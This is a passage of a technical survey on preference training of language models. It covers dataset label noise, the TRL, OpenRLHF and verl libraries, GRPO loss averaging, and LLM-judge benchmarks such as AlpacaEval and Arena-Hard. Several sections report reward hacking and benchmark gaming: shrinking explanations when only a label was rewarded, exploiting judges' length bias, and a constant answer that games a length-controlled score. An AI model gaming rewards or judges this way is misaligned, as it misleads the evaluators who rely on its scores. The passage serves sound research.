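TL;DR also covers a narrow range of subjects, and about two thirds of its posts ask about relationships. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models still summarized news well, which suggests that what the models learned was not specific to relationship advice. In the DPO paper's test on news, DPO still did better than PPO, but DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was only 36%, and PPO's was only 26%.

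The labels in HH-RLHF are noisier than those in TL;DR. Anthropic reported that annotators agreed on 63% of helpfulness comparisons. If every pair has a right answer and annotators make mistakes independently at the same rate, each label is right about 75% of the time. A small check supports that estimate. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), three researchers relabeled 160 pairs, and their majority verdict contradicted the original label in 25% of them. In another 25%, they considered both responses bad.

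Errors in the test set can lower a good model's score. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched HH-RLHF for labels that conflicted with those of similar dialogues and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the suspicious cases. Trained models' predictions contradicted 73–83% of the test labels that Gemini rejected, and each mismatch lowered their measured accuracy. Some of these labels may reflect human tastes that language models do not share. However, the share contradicted rose to 87–95% for labels that models from three companies all rejected. Correcting or removing suspicious training pairs raised accuracy on the whole test set by only about half a percentage point.

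Researchers have dealt with the noise by making their own versions of the data. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned training set of about 73,000 pairs, which leaves out about 3,600 that were empty, repetitive, toxic or too evenly matched to judge. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* lists a filtered version with 154,076 training pairs and a helpfulness-only version with 118,263, compared with 160,800 in the full set. HH-RLHF results in two papers may therefore come from models trained on different data.

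### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still using both datasets in late 2026. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (April 2026) follows the DPO paper's setup closely, with Pythia-2.8B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge. It reports a 68% win rate on TL;DR for its new method, against 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. On HH-RLHF, PPO did slightly worse than the supervised model it started from (45.5% against 46.2%). So a weak PPO baseline was still in use on HH-RLHF three years after the DPO paper, which makes a new method's lead over PPO look larger.

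Other papers from 2026 use the same data but compute different scores:

- *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) draws 50 test items from each dataset, repeats this five times and uses GPT-4o as the judge, with prompts from a 2025 paper. Even with 250 different items, sampling error alone would be about 3 percentage points.
- *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) uses 500 HH-RLHF prompts and shows each pair to the judge in both orders. A response wins only if the judge prefers it both times.
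- *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reports a "win-score" for HH-RLHF, which is 1 plus the difference between wins and losses divided by the number of comparisons. A model with 60 wins and 40 losses scores 1.2.
- *SAW* (2026) has no win rate for TL;DR. Gemini 3 Flash grades each summary against a written scale instead.

Some researchers now use only part of the data. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) pairs HH-RLHF prompts with new responses from GPT-5.1. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) replaces both datasets with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have several human judgments for each item.

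The TL;DR labels may also be less useful for training newer models. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B against the summaries that labelers had chosen in the dataset's test pairs. The model won 41% of these comparisons before any training on the task, but only 21% after supervised training and DPO on 307 human-labeled pairs. It needed about 6,000 pairs to regain its original win rate, and reached 53% with 12,000. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best result was 59% for human data and 72% for pairs that language models had written and labeled. The judge was also a language model, so it may have favored training on the model-written pairs. Judges often disagreed on this task. Two of the team's members chose the same summary in 60% of a small sample, and two LLM judges did so in 66% of a larger one.

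A paper can also use a shared dataset without any shared test. In *OR ELSE*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) replaced the sharp cutoff in PPO with a smoother rule and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF prompts. Their only measure of quality was the score their own reward model gave responses during training. Across three seeds, the new rule raised the average final score from 0.195 to 0.500. The reward model was trained on 8,000 HH-RLHF pairs and ordered only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly. Even if its scores were accurate, a response scoring 0.305 higher than another would be preferred only about 58% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

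Rane and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not measure human preference on new prompts. Other researchers also cannot compare their results with 0.500, because each reward model has its own scale. The score would not have revealed the failure in the 2024 reproduction either, because the two policies that ran their words together earned higher rewards than the others.

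## TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, the libraries that set common practice

Most researchers never make the 25 coding choices in the Reddit reproduction, because they train with a library whose developers have already made them. According to *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), verl, TRL and OpenRLHF had the most GitHub stars in October 2026 among libraries that are built for reinforcement learning on language models and run their own training loop. TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) dates from 2020 and belongs to Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, maintains verl. OpenRLHF is not a company project, although engineers from several Chinese technology companies helped build it. Older libraries such as CarperAI's trlX and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat also offered PPO for large models.

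### One training step

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for each part of a PPO step on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The step took 471 seconds with 1,024 prompts and 16 GPUs.

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt (263 seconds). The library hands this work to an inference engine, here vLLM, which generates many responses in parallel.
2. The reward model scores the responses, the reference model supplies probabilities for the KL penalty, and the value model makes its predictions (33 seconds).
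3. The library estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. In the simplest version of PPO, if the value model expected 0.5 and the response earned 0.8, the advantage is 0.3. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt instead. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token of the successful response gets 1.73 and every other token gets −0.58.
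4. The library computes the loss. For each token, it multiplies PPO's probability ratio by the advantage and limits the result. It then combines all the tokens into one number.
5. The optimizer updates the policy and the value model (171 seconds, including the loss). The library copies the new weights to the inference engine (4 seconds), and the next step begins.

Generation is slow because the policy produces one token at a time. In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured GPU use below 40% during this stage. They also point out that a few long responses can delay the whole batch, because the stage lasts until the longest response ends.

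PPO keeps four models in memory, and much of the difference between libraries is in how they place these models on GPUs. DeepSpeed-Chat splits all four across the same GPUs. The 2024 version of OpenRLHF puts the models on separate groups of GPUs, which leaves more memory for generation. verl supports both arrangements. In 2024, TRL saved memory by merging the policy and the value model into one network. Hu and colleagues listed TRL as unable to train a 70-billion-parameter model with PPO, and trained a model of that size with OpenRLHF on 32 GPUs.

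The three libraries now share many algorithms. Pan's October 2026 catalog lists both GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each response with the average of the others, in all three.

| | TRL | OpenRLHF | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Hugging Face | Independent contributors | ByteDance |
| GitHub stars | 19,551 | 10,097 | 23,926 |
| GRPO and RLOO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PPO with a value model | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
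| Methods added from 2025 or later | 24 | 9 | 30 |

The missing PPO entry for TRL reflects a recent change, since Yan and colleagues used TRL's PPO as their baseline in 2025. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, gives ease of use as OpenRLHF's main advantage. It also lists two training engines and two inference engines that work with verl, which makes verl easier to adapt to different hardware.

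### Speed comparisons

Most published speed comparisons come from the developers of the winning system. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) compares Microsoft's library with Hugging Face's standard multi-GPU setup, and *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper that introduced verl, compares verl with OpenRLHF and others. OpenRLHF's developers later timed it against TRL, and *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) quotes the result in its audit of training and evaluation code. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, because it comes from a team at Meta that had no library of its own to promote and timed TRL and verl to find the faster one for its project.

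| Comparison | Setting | Speedup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat over Hugging Face's setup | PPO, several GPUs | 1.4–10.5× | *DeepSpeed-Chat* |
| OpenRLHF over DeepSpeed-Chat | PPO, Llama 2 7B to 70B, 16–32 GPUs | 1.8–2.5× | Hu and colleagues |
| verl over OpenRLHF | PPO, several model sizes | 3.25× on average, up to 5.9× | *HybridFlow* |
| verl over OpenRLHF | PPO, 7B model, 128 GPUs | 1.7× | *HybridFlow* |
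| OpenRLHF over TRL | GRPO, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.1× | Masters and colleagues |
| verl over TRL | GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GSM8K | 2.0× | Liu and colleagues at Meta |
| verl over TRL | GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, content moderation | 2.5× | Liu and colleagues at Meta |

Multiplying these ratios would not give a reliable ranking of all the systems, because the models, hardware and software versions differ. Versions can differ even within one comparison. *ReaL* (2024) reports up to 3.6 times the throughput of four rivals, but it tested verl with vLLM 0.6.3 and OpenRLHF with vLLM 0.4.2. Generation takes about half of a step, so some of the difference between those two libraries may come from vLLM.

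Configuration also affects throughput comparisons. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports up to 3.0 times OpenRLHF's throughput and up to 1.5 times verl's. It attributes OpenRLHF's low throughput to smaller training batches, which were necessary because the library couldn't move model parameters off the GPU. But Hu and colleagues' 2024 example script already has a setting to move the reward and reference models' parameters off the GPU, so different settings might have narrowed the gap.

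The libraries' own timers are no more reliable. Masters and colleagues found that TRL's step timer covers only the gradient calculation and the update, while verl's covers the whole step. For the 471-second step above, a timer like TRL's would show at most 171 seconds.

Faster steps are useful only if the policy still learns, so Yan and colleagues measured the time needed to reach a given reward. On preference data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, their modified PPO reached a reward of 4.17 in 2,300 minutes, while TRL's PPO took 4,300. This comparison would expose software that runs quickly but learns badly, but it can't show whether the reward model judged the responses correctly. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses to 160 prompts. It preferred the model trained with OpenRLHF's PPO to the supervised model 64% of the time, and the model trained with DPO 60% of the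 time. The standard error is almost 4 points, so the test confirms that both implementations work but doesn't establish which is better.

### Averaging the loss

In the fourth stage of the training step, the way the library averages the loss affects what the policy learns. For a batch with one answer of 10 tokens and one of 100, the library can average the loss within each answer and then average the two results, or it can average over all 110 tokens at once.

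| Rule | Weight of each token in the short answer | Weight of each token in the long answer | Total weight of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer first | 5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Average over all tokens | 0.9% | 0.9% | 91% |

Under the first rule, each token of the short answer counts ten times as much as a token of the long one. If both answers are correct, training reinforces the short one more strongly per token. If both are wrong, it penalizes the long one less per token. The policy can therefore learn to write short correct answers and long wrong ones.

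The original version of GRPO averages the token loss within each answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this partly explains why responses grow longer during training, which many researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. They also checked several popular PPO implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so the division is harmless.

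Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") is a proposed correction to GRPO that divides by a constant instead of the response length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If one of eight answers is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and dividing by it roughly triples the advantages, whereas if four are correct, it is 0.5 and the advantages only double.

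The same averaging rule can give different results depending on how answers are divided into local batches. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model, mentions that its software averaged over all the tokens in each local batch, so the result shifted slightly with the size of that batch. In the extreme case, one GPU holds the 10-token answer and another holds the 100-token answer. Each GPU averages over its own tokens, and the library then averages the two results. The outcome is the same as under the first rule in the table, although the settings specify the second.

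### One name for several computations

Masters and colleagues examined 50 code repositories in April 2026 and found such differences throughout. TRL had five incompatible variants of GRPO in a single configuration file. TRL, verl and OpenRLHF also had different defaults for averaging the loss, for limiting probability ratios and for dropping groups in which every response earns the same reward. Another team therefore can't repeat an experiment from the statement "we trained with GRPO" alone.

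The libraries also handled failed reward calculations differently. When one of verl's reward functions timed out, the response got a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. That zero lowered the group's average, which raised the advantage of every other response in the group. TRL left a missing reward out of the sum, and OpenRLHF recorded no reward if a remote reward model failed.

Some differences come from outside the library. An OpenRLHF user reported that reward curves diverged between two minor versions of vLLM, even with the same random seed. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built the AlignTune toolkit on top of TRL and Unsloth, describe how Unsloth speeds up training by modifying Hugging Face's model code for every program in the same session. The same configuration can therefore train differently depending on which library the script imports first.

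Two names can also refer to nearly the same computation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, shows that the advantages in RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor. With eight responses per prompt, the factor is 8/7, which amounts to a slightly different learning rate.

The effect of these choices on scores is less clear. Masters and colleagues attribute large gains to the averaging rule alone. A model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which was 7.3 points above one comparison model and 15.7 above another. But other teams had trained those models, and Liu and colleagues' recipe also specified the starting model, training questions and prompt template. The template alone can have a large effect. Before any training, the same starting model averaged 38% on five mathematics tests with no template and 0% with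 the template from DeepSeek's R1 work. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so 7.3 points is about two answers.

Direct comparisons suggest that the averaging rule affects length more than accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers from growing longer while reasoning performance stayed about the same. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports no clear gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO in training agents that search for information. Length still matters in preference training because human and LLM judges often favour longer responses, so a new averaging rule could raise a win rate without improving the responses.

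Researchers could settle more of these questions if they published complete records of their runs. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) collects nearly 25,000 runs, totaling about 72,000 hours of training, and records each run's settings, software versions, random seed and exact command. In one case study, researchers changed how PPO trains its value model and compared the new runs with stored ones instead of rerunning the baseline. The change hurt performance on Atari games but made little difference on simulated physics tasks. The collection covers games and robot control, but there is no equivalent for training language models on preferences.

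### Defaults as unwritten standards

A default affects every user who does not change it, including users of other software built on the same library. Unsloth's reinforcement learning code builds on TRL, and Unsloth has four times as many GitHub stars as TRL. In August 2025, TRL changed its default GRPO loss to average over all tokens. Two teams that used "GRPO in TRL" with default settings, one before the change and one after, therefore trained with different losses.

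TRL also sets the KL penalty to zero by default. In the Dr. GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues give the usual argument for doing this with verifiable rewards, which a program computes. They argue that a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, is just as accurate on unfamiliar text, so the penalty only uses memory and slows learning.

The same argument supports keeping the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model, as the stock praise in GRUE's film-review task showed. Hu and colleagues' example script for PPO with a reward model set the penalty's weight to 0.01. TRL users who switch from mathematics problems to human preferences have to turn the penalty on.

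Reward hacking can also occur with verifiable rewards. In the experiments at Meta, which used no KL penalty, the policy had to explain a moderation decision and then give a label, but the reward checked only the label. The explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

### Which new methods get into the libraries

Once a method is in a library, anyone can turn it on with a setting. Pan traced how often methods get into seven libraries: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, Alibaba's ROLL, slime and AReaL. Pan screened computer science papers from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,939 that concerned both language models and reinforcement learning, of which 1,598 proposed a general training method. By mid-October 2026, 37 of those 1,598 (2.3%) had reached at least one library. Seven were in three or more, and only one was on by default without any other setting.

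To compare older and newer papers fairly, Pan grouped them by quarter and counted the methods that a library added within 180 days. Over five quarters, the number of new methods rose from 72 to 386, but the number added stayed between 5 and 7, so the share fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. The libraries' maintainers may be unable to take on more methods, or the extra papers may contain few ideas worth adding.

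Of the 1,561 methods that no library included, 1,500 never came up in any library's public discussions, and maintainers publicly declined or redirected only 12. Code submissions for these methods often went unanswered, and 17 of the 28 were still open after a median of 196 days.

Pan then compared 31 included methods from 2025 with a random sample of 150 others from the same year.

| Trait of the paper | Included | Not included |
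|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, limit, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage or another model | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Set out to fix a named training failure | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

The differences in model size and type of change remained after Pan removed papers from the companies that maintain the libraries, so favouritism toward colleagues does not explain them. But the sample is small, and these traits often go together. A company with enough computing power for a 30-billion-parameter model may also have better engineers and more contact with maintainers.

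A method's inclusion in a library is weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives. It shows that somebody thought the method worth adding and that the code passed review. Contributors showed training results in 26 of 88 successful submissions and 9 of 28 unsuccessful ones, about the same rate. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio for the whole response, reached TRL three days after its paper appeared, which left almost no time for an independent test.

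The features a library includes can depend only loosely on experimental evidence, as one correction to the KL penalty shows. An NVIDIA developer added the correction to NeMo-RL as an option in June 2025, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix made the same correction standard in every NeMo-RL run with a KL penalty.

Technical reports on large models give some evidence of use. Pan read reports on 13 open models with at least 100 billion parameters, and 6 stated that training had used at least one of the 13 recent methods found in three or more libraries. The list of methods includes some from model reports and other sources outside the 1,598 papers. These reports confirm that some developers found the methods useful at scale, but they rarely allow a comparison with training without those methods.

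If a method was never added to a library, its absence is even weaker evidence about its merit. Maintainers may never have heard of it, or it may need an extra model that does not fit the library's design. Other researchers will still find it harder to use as a baseline, while an included method can become the standard comparison within weeks.

### What this means for training on preferences

Most of the recent methods target verifiable rewards. Pan's count of 1,598 also leaves out variants of DPO and papers on fitting reward models, so it is of little use for judging progress in those areas. The 13 widely included methods address problems such as unstable training, drifting response length and mismatches between the inference and training software, but none addresses a reward model that gives high scores to bad responses.

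Some of these methods also help in preference training, since unstable updates are a problem with any reward. Others do little there, such as dynamic sampling, which six of the seven libraries offer. It skips prompts whose responses all earn the same reward, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between them. Such ties are common when answers are graded only as right or wrong. A reward model gives scores with many decimal places, so ties are rare and the filter would hardly ever apply.

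GRPO's division by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 1.00 and 1.02. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the second only 50.5% of the time. GRPO subtracts the average of 1.01, divides by the standard deviation of 0.01 and gives the two responses advantages of −1 and +1. A correct and an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem, with rewards of 1 and 0, would get the same advantages, so the policy learns as much from a difference that may be noise as from a clear success and failure. TRL, OpenRLHF and verl all have a setting that turns off the division, which avoids this problem.

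## AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, win rates judged by a language model

In early 2023, researchers could train a model on preferences with open code, but they still needed paid annotators to find out whether people liked the result. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed using language models as a cheap substitute for annotators in both training and testing. Its test became AlpacaEval. Researchers now usually cite results on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard as evidence that a new preference-training method works.

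### AlpacaFarm, a simulation of human feedback

AlpacaFarm is meant for comparing methods, not for producing a finished model. Researchers try many methods on simulated preferences, then repeat the most promising ones with human annotators. The package includes simulated annotators, an automated test and working code for several methods, such as PPO, DPO and best-of-N sampling.

Each of the 13 simulated annotators is a prompt to an OpenAI model, and they differ in the model, the format and the worked examples. When they label training data, the simulator flips a quarter of their choices at random, because real annotators are inconsistent. A thousand comparisons cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of crowdworkers. Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker.

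The automated test has 805 instructions from five public datasets. A model's score is its win rate against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. To check that the instructions resembled real use, the team also scored its systems on 200 requests that people had typed into a public demo of Stanford's Alpaca model. The two sets of win rates were almost perfectly correlated (r² = 0.97).

The main check was to run the whole process twice on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, once with simulated preferences and judges and once with crowdworkers giving the preferences and doing the judging.

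| Method | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-N responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on chosen responses) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

PPO scored higher than the model it started from, which was supervised on 10,000 examples, by about 10 points in simulation and 11 with people. The team reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human results. That figure includes models the team had not trained, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, for which the simulation replaced only the judge. For the six systems in the table, the correlation is 0.94 because the simulation puts the two supervised models in the wrong order. Six systems is a small sample,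 and with standard errors of 1.7 points, some neighboring systems are too close to separate. The check therefore shows that AlpacaFarm can tell a strong method from a weak one, but not that it can rank two similar methods.

AlpacaFarm reproduced overoptimization. With human preferences, win rates rose as PPO and best-of-N sampling pushed the reward higher, then fell. The same happened with the 13 noisy simulated annotators. With a single GPT-4 prompt in their place, win rates never fell, and best-of-1024 sampling looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. The single prompt was too consistent. Its labels differed from the majority of three repeated labels only about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy annotators. Less noise in the labels gives a more accurate reward model, which is harder to exploit.

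The noise makes the simulator realistic, but models trained on it perform worse. Crowdworkers preferred the PPO model trained in the noisy simulation to text-davinci-003 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the supervised model it started from. The rate was 50% for PPO trained with the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% for PPO trained on human preferences.

### How the three benchmarks work

AlpacaEval kept the 805 instructions but replaced the pool of annotators with a single judge. In version 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model.

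| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 two-turn questions | 805 instructions | 500 user prompts |
| Reference | None | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 version |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Score | Average grade from 1 to 10 | Win rate, raw and length-controlled | Win rate |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answer to each turn, and the model's score is the average of the 160 grades.

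AlpacaEval gives the judge the instruction and both responses in random order, and the judge outputs the label of the better one. The benchmark records the probability the judge assigns to each label. A probability of 70% for the tested model's response counts as 0.7 of a win. The win rate is the average over all 805 instructions.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models.

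1. They took 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, conversations of several turns and prompts not in English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics.
2. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy.
3. They dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five.
4. They drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

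The resulting prompts are mostly technical problems. The judge must write its own answer before comparing the two responses on a five-point scale, and a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. It judges each pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model at a cost of about $20. A Bradley-Terry model converts these judgments into a win rate. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard judge prompts, both reproduced in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), also state different criteria. AlpacaEval's mentions only quality and relevance, while Arena-Hard's includes instructions to correct mistakes and to consider whether answers are helpful, relevant and concise.

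Li and colleagues measured how well each benchmark separates 20 leading models by counting the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2 83% and MT-Bench 23%. A small difference on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

### Biases of LLM judges

The case for LLM judges rests on their agreement with people. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers were swapped. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with the experts was close to 100% when one model was far better than the other, but only about 70% when the models were similar, as two versions of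 a training method usually are.

The same team measured three biases in the judges of 2023.

| Bias | Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Same verdict after two similar answers swap places | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| Length | Prefers an answer with a reworded copy of its own list added | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Own style | Extra win rate for its own answers, compared with human verdicts | 10 points | None | 25 points |

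The position test was deliberately hard, since both answers came from the same model and even people could not always tell them apart. When GPT-4 was inconsistent, it usually favored the first answer. The length test used only 23 answers. Zheng and colleagues considered the evidence that judges favor their own style inconclusive, because the judges also favored some other models.

Some of these problems have simple remedies. Judging each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, cancels most of the position bias. As a judge of answers to mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even for questions it could solve by itself. When it first solved the question on its own and then saw its solution next to the two answers, it made this mistake in only 3 of 20.

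A preference for style over accuracy is harder to remove. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had Arena-Hard's judge rate responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as well as overall. Across models, the overall rating correlated almost perfectly with style, at 0.88 with correctness and at 0.11 with conciseness. They then altered one model's responses and measured how much its score fell.

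| Change to every response | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the sarcasm ran through the whole response while the error affected one fact. Still, a 13% loss probably understates how much the error would matter to a user who relies on the answer.

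### Length control, step by step

The easiest bias to exploit on AlpacaEval was the judge's preference for longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary responses from 50% to 64%. Telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 23%.

Their correction estimates the win rate at equal length with a logistic regression, as OpenAI's did for Reddit summaries, but adds a term for the instruction:

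P(judge prefers the model) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the reference. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. Because tanh levels off, a response two standard deviations longer gains only slightly more than one that is one standard deviation longer (0.96 against 0.76). In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction and ψ is how much that difficulty affects this model.

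1. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ for each of the 805 instructions from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. For each model separately, they fit θ, φ and ψ to the judge's verdicts. A new entry therefore does not change anyone else's score.
3. They set the length term to zero, calculate the probability for each instruction and average the results.

Suppose θ is 0, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0 and every response is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. Then z is 0.76 and the raw win rate is 68%. Without the length term, z is 0 and the length-controlled win rate is 50%, so the model's entire lead came from length.

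Length control raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance. Li and colleagues found a lower correlation of 0.92 among 20 leading models, which are harder to rank.

The correction also moved many models on the leaderboard. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short responses rose 20 places, while several open models with long responses fell 8. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the length bias, intentionally or not.

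Their own tests show that some of the length bias remains. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's win rates with the concise and detailed prompts shrank from 41 points to 10, but the gap for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 shrank only from 14 to 12. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a detailed answer can be more useful. The regression cannot separate useful detail from padding, and it assumes that users want to compare responses of equal length.

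The correction also created a new weakness. If a developer cuts a model's bad responses down to a few characters, the regression can attribute the losses to length and remove them. With this trick, GPT-4's score rose from a raw 3.7% to a length-controlled 25.9%. The team added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value, which reduced the score to 12.2%, still about three times the raw figure. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a constant answer that ignored the question reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

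### Higher win rates without matching gains

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced one of the most successful methods on these benchmarks. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and defines a response's reward as

r(x, y) = (β / number of tokens in y) × ln π(y | x)

The reward is β times the average log probability per token. Training pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected one's by at least a set margin. Without the division by length, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.9% instead of 21.5%.

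The best SimPO model was trained from Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.1% to 72.4%, well above the 55.0% of a newer GPT-4 Turbo and the 40.5% of Claude 3 Opus. Human voters on Chatbot Arena also ranked the new model above the original, but only moved it from 36th place to 25th. That was the best result for any model under 10 billion parameters, so the improvement was real, but the AlpacaEval score greatly overstated how the model compared with much larger ones.

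Meng and colleagues also ran tests with fixed correct answers, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows results for the Mistral model after supervised fine-tuning alone and after four preference methods. KTO and ORPO are other alternatives to DPO.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 8.4% | 1.3% | 6.3 | 40.4% | 28.1% |
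| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 7.3 | 53.1% | 21.8% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 5.6% | 7.0 | 56.6% | 38.5% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 7.0% | 7.3 | 47.9% | 42.2% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 7.3 | 50.7% | 22.2% |

All four methods made the model more truthful, so the gains were not limited to benchmarks scored by LLM judges. But SimPO, which clearly had the highest win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, made the model worse at mathematics, while ORPO made it much better. Win rates alone would not have shown this difference. The paper suggests that ORPO did well because it keeps a supervised loss during preference training.

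Feuer and colleagues found a similar pattern with a larger set of tests. Their SOS-Bench combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They further trained three supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B with DPO and compared the scores before and after.

| Supervised dataset | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
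|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

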